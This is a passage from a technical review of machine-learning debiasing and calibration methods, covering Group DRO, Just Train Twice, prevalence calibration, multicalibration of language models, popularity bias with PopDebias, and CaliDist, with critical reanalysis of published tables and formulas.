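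Their remedy is to recalibrate the helper before training the main model. They tried temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration, which fits a whole matrix of numbers to the logarithms of the helper's probabilities and can change its answers. They measured the helper's error with a classwise version of ECE, which checks the probability of every label. These are the results for product of experts with the word-overlap helper:

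| Correction to the helper | Helper's classwise ECE | Helper's accuracy (%) | Main model on MNLI (%) | Main model on HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.83 | 54.8 | 82.8 | 68.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.70 | 54.8 | 83.9 | 69.1 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 4.47 | 69.9 | 84.1 | 70.7 |

Dirichlet calibration gives better results, but it also raised the helper's accuracy by 15 points, so we cannot credit its gain to calibration alone. Temperature scaling is a cleaner test because it leaves the helper's answers unchanged. Its 1-point gain on HANS is small compared with the standard deviation of about 3 points between training runs. However, accuracy rose on both MNLI and HANS in all six of Xiong and colleagues' tests of temperature scaling. These tests covered three debiasing methods (reweighting, product of experts and a close variant of product of experts), each with the word-overlap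 helper and with a shallow model trained on 2,000 pairs.

The hypothesis-only helper was underconfident instead, so recalibrating it increased its confidence. MNLI accuracy then fell slightly for the same three methods, as the theory predicts. Their accuracy on the hard pairs rose by 0.1 to 0.2 points in one version of the set and by 0.6 to 1.1 points in another. With learned-mixin, which the theory does not cover, recalibrating the word-overlap helper reduced HANS accuracy from 65.5 to 63.2 per cent. In image classification, the gains were inconsistent.

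Xiong and colleagues measured only accuracy for the main model. Their results support the claim that a better calibrated helper makes debiasing more effective, but they don't show whether the debiased model's own confidence became more accurate.

### Larger and newer models

Larger models do better on HANS even without a helper. Wu, Gardner and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on ordinary MNLI and reached 75.7 per cent, more than any of the debiased BERT models above. They then added generated sentence pairs, filtered to weaken the link between surface features and labels, and the score rose to 78.7 per cent. Their main results measure only accuracy.

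The shortcut still appears in much larger language models. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, when prompted with the task, correctly classifies 98.9 per cent of the entailed HANS pairs and 42.3 per cent of the non-entailed pairs. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) finds that accuracy drops well below HANS levels when several misleading cues appear together, and that existing debiasing methods help only partly.

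Debiased training can also help large language models. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results on HANS and PAWS than ordinary fine-tuning, with no loss on the original tasks. The comparison measures task performance, not the models' confidence.

In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) measured calibration on HANS for "decision models", language models adapted to return probabilities over a fixed list of options in one pass. Those with at least 4 billion parameters had an ECE between 0.030 and 0.087. Gemma4-8B, a conventional language model, had an ECE of 0.144 when its confidence came from the probability of a single answer token, and 0.378 when it wrote its answer as structured text. The test used only 300 examples, so chance alone could produce an ECE of a few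 hundredths.

Delaunay also found that the "confidence" these decision models return measures how concentrated the probabilities are. In one example, the leading option has a probability of 0.896, but the reported confidence is 0.632. Anyone who reads the reported confidence as the chance of being right could mistake a calibrated model for an underconfident one.

These models reached a low ECE on HANS as released, without a helper to remove word overlap, so a low ECE there does not necessarily come from debiasing. The overall ECE on HANS can also be misleading, because half of the pairs are bias-aligned. If Llama 3.1 8B assigned a confidence of 0.706 to every pair, its overall ECE would be zero, even though it would be underconfident by 28 points on the entailed pairs and overconfident by 28 points on the rest.

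## Group-robust training and calibration within groups

Overall ECE can hide opposite errors on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples, so a test of debiasing should examine each group separately. Research on group robustness divides data this way, though mainly to measure accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a standard dataset of bird photographs placed on new backgrounds, in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so the background is a spurious feature.

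Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. An ordinarily trained classifier labelled 97.3 per cent of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0 per cent in its worst group.

### Group DRO and Just Train Twice

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so 56 images count for about 1 per cent of the total. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the average loss of the worst group instead:

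$$\min_\theta\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$ and $\ell$ is the loss of a model with weights $\theta$. Training requires a group label for every example, but the finished model does not need one.

The Group DRO objective is often not enough by itself, because a large network can fit every training example. The loss is then close to zero in all groups, which leaves little for Group DRO to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used a strong penalty on large weights or stopped training early. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the label is blond or dark hair and the spurious feature is gender. In MNLI, the spurious feature is negation.

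| Dataset | Training | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Full | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Stopped early | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Full | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Stopped early | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MNLI | Full | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MNLI | Stopped early | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

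With full training, Group DRO helped on Waterbirds but made almost no difference on the other two datasets. Early stopping did not help ordinary training, so the large gains depend on combining Group DRO with early stopping.

Labelling the group of every training example is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid most of this cost with two stages of ordinary training. The first stage trains a model for a limited number of steps and collects the set $E$ of training examples that it misclassifies. These tend to be bias-conflicting, because a briefly trained model learns the easy cue first. The second stage trains a new model that counts each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times:

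$$L = \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta).$$

Across four datasets, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75 per cent of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO. It still needs group labels on a small validation set to choose $\lambda$ and the length of the first stage. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested Group DRO and several other corrections on scarce data and found that tuning became unreliable when the validation set had few minority examples.

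### What these objectives imply for confidence

Both methods aim to improve worst-group performance, and their main results are accuracies, but the two-feature case shows how they should affect confidence. The worst group's loss in that case is smallest when the model ignores the spurious feature. An ideal Group DRO model is therefore the core-only model, which stays calibrated however the spurious feature behaves.

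Just Train Twice can reach the same model. Its first stage collects all the bias-conflicting examples, and $\lambda = 19$ gives them the same total weight as the rest. But any $\lambda$ between about 4.8 and 76 produces the same answers, and therefore the same worst-group accuracy. With $\lambda = 50$, the model's confidence would be 0.60 when the features agree and 0.91 when they disagree, and its ECE would be about 0.16 on data where the spurious feature matched the label half the time. A researcher who chooses $\lambda$ by worst-group accuracy cannot tell this model from the calibrated one.

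Robust training can also introduce miscalibration, because it matches confidence to a population in which the difficult groups are more common than they really are. Suppose a fifth of the birds a deployed model classifies are waterbirds, but training gave the two labels equal weight. If a bird's features are four times as likely in a waterbird as in a landbird, the model reports a confidence of 0.8 for "waterbird". Only half of such birds are waterbirds, because landbirds are four times as common. The model would need recalibration on data from the population it is used on, even if the background no longer influenced it.

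### Withholding low-confidence answers

One experiment connects Group DRO with confidence. In selective classification, a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes the question to someone else, such as a doctor. The share of questions it answers is its coverage. Another Stanford AI Lab article describes how Erik Jones and colleagues studied selective classification on image and text tasks, computing confidence from the models' output scores. They tracked accuracy in each group as they raised the threshold.

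Average accuracy rose reliably as coverage fell. But accuracy did not improve in some groups and fell in others, so accuracy gaps at full coverage tended to grow. When Jones and colleagues repeated the test on Group DRO models with similar accuracy across groups, withholding answers raised accuracy in every group.

A simple model reproduces both results. In this model, each answer has a signed confidence, positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong, and these values follow a normal distribution within a group, with a standard deviation of 1. Answers with values between −1 and 1 are withheld.

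| Mean signed confidence in the group | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, confident answers only |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% |

In the bottom row, more than half of the answers are wrong, and the wrong answers tend to be more confident than the right ones. The gap between the top and bottom groups widens from 44 to 64 points. If robust training brought every group to 84 per cent, withholding answers would raise them all to 96 per cent.

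Average accuracy can rise even if no group improves. In the two-feature case, when the spurious feature matches the label only half the time, the ordinary model's accuracy rises from 50 to 80 per cent if it answers only at its higher confidence level. It is still wrong on every bias-conflicting example it answers, but the average rises because it answers fewer of them.

Selective classification tests how well a model's confidence ranks its answers. Halving every confidence would change the model's ECE, but it would still withhold the same answers first. The improvement after Group DRO therefore shows that confidence separates right from wrong answers within each group, but not that answers given with 0.9 confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. To test calibration, researchers would have to compare each group's ECE before and after robust training.

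Sufficiency is another possible remedy, besides equal accuracy. In its usual form, it means that group membership carries no further information about the label once the model's score is known. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (2021) proves that if a model satisfies this criterion, withholding predictions improves performance in every group.

### Raising worst-group accuracy without retraining

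Higher worst-group accuracy does not prove that a model has stopped using the spurious feature. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, took finished models and multiplied each class's score by a fixed factor before choosing the answer:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \; s_k\, p_k.$$

The factors $s_k$ were chosen on a validation set with group labels. Temperature scaling could not have the same effect, because it never changes the answer. A second version sorts examples into 20 clusters by their internal features and fits separate factors for each cluster. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the spurious feature is a mention of a demographic group.

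| Dataset | Ordinary | Ordinary, scaled | Ordinary, scaled by cluster | Group DRO | Group DRO, scaled by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 34.5 | 82.8 | 87.2 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| Waterbirds | 76.3 | 81.6 | 89.3 | 88.0 | 90.8 |
| CivilComments | 54.5 | 65.5 | 67.0 | 67.7 | 69.6 |

Using one scaling factor per class recovered about 90 per cent of Group DRO's advantage on CelebA, 83 per cent on CivilComments and 45 per cent on Waterbirds. The network's weights did not change, so it retained whatever it had learnt about gender or background. Factors that favour the worst group usually lower average accuracy. Seo and Han also report high average accuracies after scaling, but they fitted a different set of factors for those.

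On CelebA, much of the problem seems to be that the model seldom answers "blond", the less common label. Weighting the training examples by class, without using gender, raised worst-group accuracy from 34.5 to 70.6 per cent. On Waterbirds, the same weighting made almost no difference (76.1 compared with 76.3). Class factors cannot help in the two-feature case, where the labels are equally common, because raising one label's score would correct errors on its bias-conflicting examples only by causing errors on examples of the other label.

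If scaling the probabilities $p_k$ by a few multipliers $s_k$ can produce most of Group DRO's gain, the gain may reflect a shift in the decision threshold, and a shift chosen for accuracy need not improve calibration. After scaling, the products $s_k p_k$ can be used to choose an answer but no longer estimate its probability.

### Calibration by groups

Training can target calibration directly. A score for the probability of a positive label is calibrated by groups if, in every group, the cases with a given score are positive at that rate, so that 70 per cent of those with a score of 0.7 are positive. Wald and colleagues set the same condition for every domain. The groups cannot be defined by the label, as those in Waterbirds partly are, because the only calibrated score in a group containing only waterbirds would be 1. Multicalibration extends the condition to a large collection of groups,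 which may overlap. For example, a question about medical regulation belongs to both medicine and law, and the score has to be calibrated in each.

Neither condition removes a shortcut if the calibration data contain the same correlation as the training data. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) argue that ordinary calibration by groups even requires the shortcut. Their example is detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, so a visible drain is correlated with the diagnosis. If 75 per cent of patients with a drain are ill and 25 per cent of those without one are, a score calibrated in both groups must average 0.75 in the first and 0.25 in the second. On test data where half of each group is ill, the model then overestimates the probability of illness in patients with a drain and underestimates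 it in those without.

Their remedy is to calibrate both groups to the same prevalence, meaning the share of patients who are ill. Converting a score $r$ from a group with prevalence $\pi_g$ into a score $r'$ for a common prevalence $\pi^*$ amounts to multiplying its odds by two factors, one that takes out the group's prevalence and one that puts in the common one:

$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_g}{\pi_g}\cdot\frac{\pi^*}{1-\pi^*}.$$

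With $\pi^* = 0.5$, a score of 0.75 for a patient with a drain and a score of 0.25 for a patient without one both become 0.5, because neither score adds information about the patient beyond whether a drain is present. In the two-feature case, the same conversion turns the original model into the core-only model.

Kina and Petersen tried two ways to achieve this. The first adds a penalty during training when the average score of ill patients, or of healthy ones, differs between the groups. The second leaves the model unchanged and recalibrates each group separately with beta calibration, a method related to Platt scaling, on validation data weighted so that ill and healthy patients count equally. The second way requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

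They trained models on about 2,300 X-rays from the CheXpert collection, in which 75 per cent of the ill patients had a drain. They tested one conventional network, DenseNet, and two medical foundation models with fixed weights and a small trained classifier on top. Their AUROC is the chance that an ill patient gets a higher score than a healthy one, so it concerns the diagnosis and not whether the model's answer was right. The drain points to the correct diagnosis in the aligned test set and to the wrong one in the misaligned set.

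| Model | Aligned, before | Misaligned, before | Aligned, recalibrated | Misaligned, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.995 | 0.226 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.893 | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.898 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.893 |

DenseNet had relied almost completely on drains, but its scores still contained information about the disease. Recalibration never changes the order of two patients within the same group, so all of the improvement comes from shifting the groups' scores relative to each other. Kina and Petersen conclude that the shortcut had damaged the last step of classification more than the network's internal features. They write that both AUROCs rose to 0.73, but the aligned AUROC fell from 0.995, as it should when a model loses a helpful cue.

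In the two foundation models, the correction seems to go too far. A model that ignored drains should do about equally well on both test sets, but after recalibration both models do better on the misaligned set. Recalibrating a MedImageInsight model already trained with the penalty widened this gap, lowering AUROC from 0.773 to 0.683 on the aligned set and raising it from 0.890 to 0.943 on the misaligned set. Kina and Petersen note that recalibration slightly worsens such models, without establishing why. The test split has only 100 images, with 25 ill and 25 healthy patients in each set, so an AUROC of 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.07 from chance alone.

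The study measures calibration only before correction, using a reliability diagram that shows the opposite errors in the two groups. The results after correction are AUROCs. They show that group calibration can reduce the effect of a shortcut, but not that reducing reliance on a shortcut improves calibration.

### Multicalibrated scores for language models

For language models, the groups can be kinds of question or kinds of reasoning. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, start with any score for the probability that an answer is right and correct it without touching the language model. Their algorithm looks for the combination of group $g$ and score $v$ where the quantity

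$$P(\text{score} = v,\; g)\,\bigl(v - u\bigr)^2$$

is largest, with $u$ for the share of those answers that are right. It replaces $v$ with $u$ for those answers and searches again, until the calibration error in every group is below a limit that is looser for small groups. Each correction lowers the Brier score on the calibration data by exactly the quantity above.

They applied this to Qwen3-8B, an open model that writes out its reasoning. Some groups were topics. Others came from yes-or-no questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, which another language model answered. Topics alone left errors that cancelled out. Among answers about computer security with scores between 70 and 80 per cent, the average score was 76.1 and accuracy was 74.7 per cent. But when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, accuracy was 50.0 per cent, and otherwise it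 was 90.6. These figures imply only 87 answers in total, and the pattern held more widely. The table gives Brier scores on held-out questions from four benchmarks:

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Histogram binning, no groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
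| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Here too, most of the improvement comes from simple recalibration, with plain histogram binning accounting for 65 to 86 per cent of the total. Using groups also lets the method give different scores to answers that had the same one, which binning cannot do. The method needs labelled answers that resemble those it will be applied to, and each corrected score worked best on the benchmark that Fedorova and colleagues had fitted it to. If a spurious feature defined one of the groups, the corrections would be right only as long as the feature's link to the right answer stayed the same.

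### Gender as the group

When groups are social, a model can have low calibration error and still show the behaviour that a developer wants to remove. In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) gave six open language models pairs of sentences that mention an occupation and differ only in a pronoun, such as "him" or "her". They measured confidence by the probability of each pronoun. Human annotators had marked the more biased sentence in each pair, and the study counts a model as right when it agrees with them. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with a stereotype, and a model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often its choices are stereotypical.

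They also introduced Gender-ECE, the average of the ECE on examples where the model chose the male pronoun and the ECE where it chose the female one. In another test they divided the examples by the annotators' label. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, which was badly calibrated on all three of the study's pronoun datasets, the two divisions give opposite results:

| Dataset | Model chose male | Model chose female | Annotators chose male | Annotators chose female |
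|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias | 0.438 | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.895 |
| GenderLex | 0.330 | 0.204 | 0.056 | 0.901 |

The likely reason is that Gemma chose the male pronoun almost every time, with high confidence, so it agreed with the annotators on nearly all the male examples and disagreed on nearly all the female ones. A model that always answered "male" at 95 per cent confidence would have an ECE of 0.05 on the male examples and 0.95 on the female ones. ECE computed separately for each correct label therefore mostly measures which answer the model prefers, and the same caution applies to ECE on the four groups of Waterbirds.

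Small groups make such comparisons less certain. When Sabir and colleagues measured DeepSeek-8B's ECE on random subsets of WinoBias, the average was 0.263 with 50 examples and 0.240 with 500, and the standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008.

Beta calibration, fitted on half of WinoBias and tested on the rest, cut ECE by about two-thirds or more in the five models with published results. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE fell from 0.196 to 0.067, but its choices also became more stereotypical. Its agreement with the annotators rose from 65.8 to 74.9 per cent because the correction also moved the point at which the model switches pronoun. Gemma ended with the lowest ECE of the five, 0.025, but its confidence was close to one half and it agreed with the annotators on only 54.7 per cent of examples. Sabir and colleagues state that recalibration does not reduce bias, because the associations between occupations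 and gender remain in the model.

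## Popular and distracting wrong options in multiple-choice questions

Famous names appear far more often than obscure ones in language models' training data. That familiarity becomes a spurious feature when the obscure name is the right answer. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, call the resulting errors popularity bias. In one of their examples, the open model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct answer, the less famous Marie de' Medici. They built a benchmark to measure the bias and developed a correction, PopDebias, that requires no retraining. PopDebias raised accuracy, and it lowered expected calibration error (ECE) for the two models with published figures. Both results depend heavily on how they constructed the questions.

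### How the question sets vary popularity

Abdallah and colleagues measured an option's popularity by the views of its Wikipedia page from 2015 to 2024, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Within each question they divided by the highest value, so the most popular option scores 1. An option without a page scores 0. They also compared page views with the probability that each of 22 models gives to the option's name on its own. The rank correlation averaged 0.70, so page views are a reasonable stand-in for an option's familiarity to the models.

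The benchmark has 12,210 questions from four datasets, 9,584 of them from EntityQuestions. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each question, ranging from famous to obscure. The researchers then used fixed rules to choose wrong options by popularity, making six versions of each question. They tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and used the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence. The accuracies below are averages over all models and datasets.

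| Set | Wrong options | Accuracy (%) | With PopDebias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Three at random | 42.5 | 49.6 |
| Popular trap | The three most popular, all more popular than the right answer | 43.8 | 75.8 |
| Gradient | Three in descending order of popularity, all above the right answer | 42.4 | 64.5 |
| Direct contest | The most popular and two of medium popularity | 40.1 | 55.9 |
| Reverse control | Three less popular than the right answer | 43.3 | 45.8 |
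| None of the above | The most popular and the two least popular ("None of the above" is right) | 14.5 | 25.9 |

Questions with popular wrong options were slightly easier for these models than the baseline on average, and about 6 points easier on EntityQuestions. This is the opposite of what we would expect if popular wrong options drew the models away from the right answer. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a very famous wrong option can be easy to rule out because it fits the question poorly.

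The claim rests instead on which options the models chose. In the popular trap, every wrong option is more popular than the right answer. The rank correlation between being right and the popularity of the chosen option was −0.88, but a model that guessed at random would also show a strong negative correlation. On questions that five models had answered correctly without any options, when those models got the trap version wrong, they chose a more popular option than the right answer 99.8 per cent of the time. This figure could hardly have been lower, given how the trap is built.

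Other results do suggest a preference for popular options, though a smaller one. When "None of the above" was right, the models chose the most popular name 34 per cent of the time and each of the two obscure names about 27 per cent of the time. The direct contest lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Some commercial models lost more accuracy in the popular trap. On the MuSiQue dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1 to 58.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8 to 55.4 per cent.

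### PopDebias step by step

PopDebias treats the model's probability for an option as the product of a preference for popular names and a belief about the answer, and tries to divide out the preference. It first estimates a bias strength $b$ for each question, using a small regression fitted on about a tenth of the data with known answers. The regression predicts how much more popular the model's choice is than the right answer, based on the variance of the options' popularity, the highest popularity, the popularity and popularity rank of the model's choice, and the model's confidence.

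The method then lowers each option's probability $p_i$ in proportion to its popularity and rescales the results to sum to one:

$$w_i = 1 - b\,\frac{\mathrm{Pop}_i}{\max_j \mathrm{Pop}_j}, \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i\,w_i}{\sum_j p_j\,w_j}.$$

Finally, it mixes the result with a uniform guess over the $K$ options:

$$\tilde p_i = \gamma\,q_i + \frac{1-\gamma}{K}, \qquad \gamma = 1 - b\,c\,\psi.$$

Here $c$ is the model's original confidence, and $\psi$ measures how unevenly popularity is spread over the options, from 0 when all are equally popular to 1 when one has all the popularity.

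Abdallah and colleagues work through a question with $b = 0.732$ whose right answer is C:

| Option | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Original probability | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Weight $w_i$ | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Reweighted probability $q_i$ | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The answer changes from A to C. The paper's example sets $\psi$ to 1, and the final step, which mixes in a uniform guess and is meant to reduce overconfidence, then lowers C's probability to 0.284. But the formula gives a $\psi$ of about 0.05 here, which leaves C at 0.297. The mixing step has little effect unless one option is far more popular than all the others.

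With PopDebias, accuracy in the popular trap rose by an average of 27.6 points for the eight models in the main results and 31.9 points across all 22. In the reverse control, the gains were 2.2 and 2.5 points. Abdallah and colleagues take this difference as evidence that PopDebias corrects the model only when popularity conflicts with the truth.

A simpler explanation for the gain in the trap is that PopDebias has access to the popularity scores. Always picking the least popular option would score 100 per cent there without using the question, and if PopDebias's regression model learns from trap questions, it can learn that every other option is wrong. Falcon-7B improved from 26.5 to 76.2 per cent in the trap, although it had started close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. It also scored near 25 per cent on the EntityQuestions baseline, where nothing systematically favoured popular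 wrong options. A preference for famous names therefore seems to have hidden little knowledge, and most of the added accuracy probably comes from the popularity scores.

The reverse control should have revealed this, but many of its questions apparently do not fit its description. PopDebias never favours a more popular option over a less popular one. If the right answer is the most popular option, the correction can make a right answer wrong but cannot make a wrong answer right, so accuracy cannot rise. Yet accuracy on EntityQuestions rose for all 22 models, probably because Abdallah and colleagues used random wrong options whenever a question had too few unpopular candidates. The gain of about 2 points must come from those questions, so it doesn't show that PopDebias is harmless where the popular option is right.

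### How much of the ECE fall comes from accuracy

Abdallah and colleagues report that on EntityQuestions, in the popular trap, ECE fell from 0.447 to 0.178 for Gemma-2-9b and from 0.194 to 0.064 for Llama-3-8B. If an overconfident model becomes more accurate while its confidence stays the same, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks by as much as accuracy rises. The table shows the changes in accuracy and confidence separately for Gemma. Its last column gives the reported fall in ECE as a range over the two models.

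| Set | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | Gap (points) | Fall in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 32.7 → 36.0 | 82.5 → 77.9 | 49.8 → 41.9 | 16–21% |
| Popular trap | 38.0 → 62.4 | 82.6 → 79.7 | 44.6 → 17.3 | 60–67% |
| Gradient | 35.4 → 49.1 | 82.3 → 73.6 | 46.9 → 24.5 | 48–49% |
| Direct contest | 33.2 → 40.2 | 82.4 → 76.6 | 49.2 → 36.4 | 26–39% |
| Reverse control | 33.1 → 34.3 | 81.7 → 79.4 | 48.6 → 45.1 | 7–11% |
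| None of the above | 5.8 → 15.6 | 79.1 → 65.8 | 73.3 → 50.2 | 28–30% |

In the trap condition, Gemma's accuracy rose by 24.4 points and its ECE fell by 26.9 points, so the accuracy gain alone could explain about nine tenths of the fall in ECE. Average confidence dropped by only 2.9 points, while the popularity scores helped Gemma choose better answers. In the baseline, reverse control and "None of the above" conditions, confidence fell by more than accuracy rose, but a gap of 42 to 50 points remained between them.

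Gemma and Llama-3-8B are favourable cases because they were badly overconfident before the correction, and most of the other models were not. For 15 of the 22 models, the correction widened the gap between average confidence and accuracy in the EntityQuestions trap, because accuracy rose far above confidence. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy rose from 46.9 to 90.6 per cent while its average confidence rose from 37.5 to 53.4 per cent, so its underconfidence grew from 9 to 37 points. ECE can't be smaller than this gap, so it was at least 0.37 after the correction.

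Abdallah and colleagues compared PopDebias with prompts and with a correction for the position of the options, but not with temperature scaling. A high enough temperature, fitted on the same labelled questions without popularity scores, would have lowered Gemma's average confidence to its original accuracy of 38 per cent. Some calibration error might have remained in individual confidence bins, and Gemma's accuracy would not have changed.

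### Adding answer options to open questions

Wrong options can also affect calibration by changing the task. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested six models on the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. The models answered each question first without options, and then with a choice between the right answer and three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini. Asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one model answered "Geoffrey Hinton" with 93 per cent confidence, but the right answer is Michio Sugeno.

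| Model | Accuracy without options (%) | ECE without options | Accuracy with options (%) | ECE with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1 | 0.450 | 73.4 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4 | 0.612 | 65.4 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5 | 0.750 | 47.4 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6 | 0.799 | 44.6 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8 | 0.810 | 44.0 | 0.361 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5 | 0.799 | 45.6 | 0.367 |

Adding options lowered ECE by 0.41 to 0.45 for every model and raised accuracy by 38 to 45 points. As with Gemma in the popular trap, the rise in accuracy is large enough to explain nearly all of the fall in ECE. The options made the questions easier but barely changed the models' confidence. If the models were overconfident at every level of confidence, their average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which is 80 to 86 per cent without options and 77 to 82 per cent with them.

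Guessing explains part of the higher accuracy. If Llama 3 8B got the same 4.8 per cent of questions right and guessed the rest, it would score about 29 per cent. Its actual score of 44 per cent suggests that it also identified some correct answers that it could not produce unaided.

In Chhikara's results, the larger models were harder to distract, as measured by the share of answers a model got right without options but wrong with them. This share was 9 per cent for GPT-4o (137 of about 1,520 answers) and GPT-4 Turbo, and 28 to 30 per cent for the four smaller models. Chhikara concludes instead that larger models are more easily distracted, because when adding options changed whether an answer was right, the change was for the worse in 8.0 per cent of cases for GPT-4o and 4 to 6 per cent for the other models. That is a less direct measure of distraction, since it also depends on how many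 answers the options improved.

### Distraction as a warning sign

A model's reaction to a misleading hint can also indicate how far to trust its answer. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) uses this reaction to adjust the model's confidence without changing its answers. Because accuracy stays fixed, any fall in ECE must come from the confidence scores, which makes CaliDist a cleaner test of calibration than PopDebias.

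CaliDist first records the model's answer and its confidence $p$. It then asks the question again with a hint towards each of the other options. The hint can be an assertion ("Wikipedia claims that the answer is …"), a probing question ("Do you think the answer could be …?") or a misleading sentence inserted into the text itself. With $k$ hints, and $p_j$ for the confidence in the answer given after hint $j$, the method computes

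$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j:\ \text{answer changed}} p_j, \qquad \delta = \Bigl|\,p - \frac{1}{k}\sum_j p_j\Bigr|, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta}.$$

The instability $\mu$ is high if the model switches answers with confidence, and $\delta$ is high if the hints change its confidence. After rescaling $\lambda$ to run from 0 to 10, CaliDist multiplies the original confidence by a number between 0 and 1:

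$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p}{1+e^{-\beta(\lambda-\alpha)}}.$$

Two hundred labelled examples determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which are chosen to minimise the Brier score.

Suppose $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and there is no rescaling. If a model answers with 0.9 confidence and keeps its answer after every hint, but its confidence falls to 0.4, then $\mu = 0$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 2$, and the adjusted confidence is 0.45. If it instead switches answers every time with 0.95 confidence, $\lambda$ is 1 and the adjusted confidence is 0.24. The multiplier never exceeds 1, so CaliDist cannot correct underconfidence.

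Jawad and Caragea tested six models on seven datasets, including MNLI and several multiple-choice sets. Answers that the models kept despite the hints were usually right. Accuracy was often above 80 or 90 per cent when $\mu$ was 0.2 or less, and it dropped sharply as $\mu$ rose. The table shows averages over the seven datasets for two of the models, with confidence taken from output probabilities. Self-consistency uses agreement among 15 samples as the confidence.

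| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, ECE | Llama 3.1 8B, Brier | Qwen3 8B, ECE | Qwen3 8B, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.152 | 0.209 | 0.263 | 0.265 |
| Self-consistency | 0.187 | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.284 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.074 | 0.182 | 0.241 | 0.250 |
| CaliDist, assertions | 0.044 | 0.180 | 0.038 | 0.176 |

For Llama, CaliDist has a lower ECE than temperature scaling but almost the same Brier score. For Qwen, CaliDist looks far better on both measures, but the comparison is doubtful because temperature scaling hardly helped. On MSciNLI, a set of sentence pairs from scientific papers, Qwen's original ECE and Brier score are both 0.386, which is what a model would get if it were 100 per cent confident in every answer and right 61.4 per cent of the time. A higher temperature should be able to correct such uniform overconfidence, so the fitted temperature was probably too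 low.

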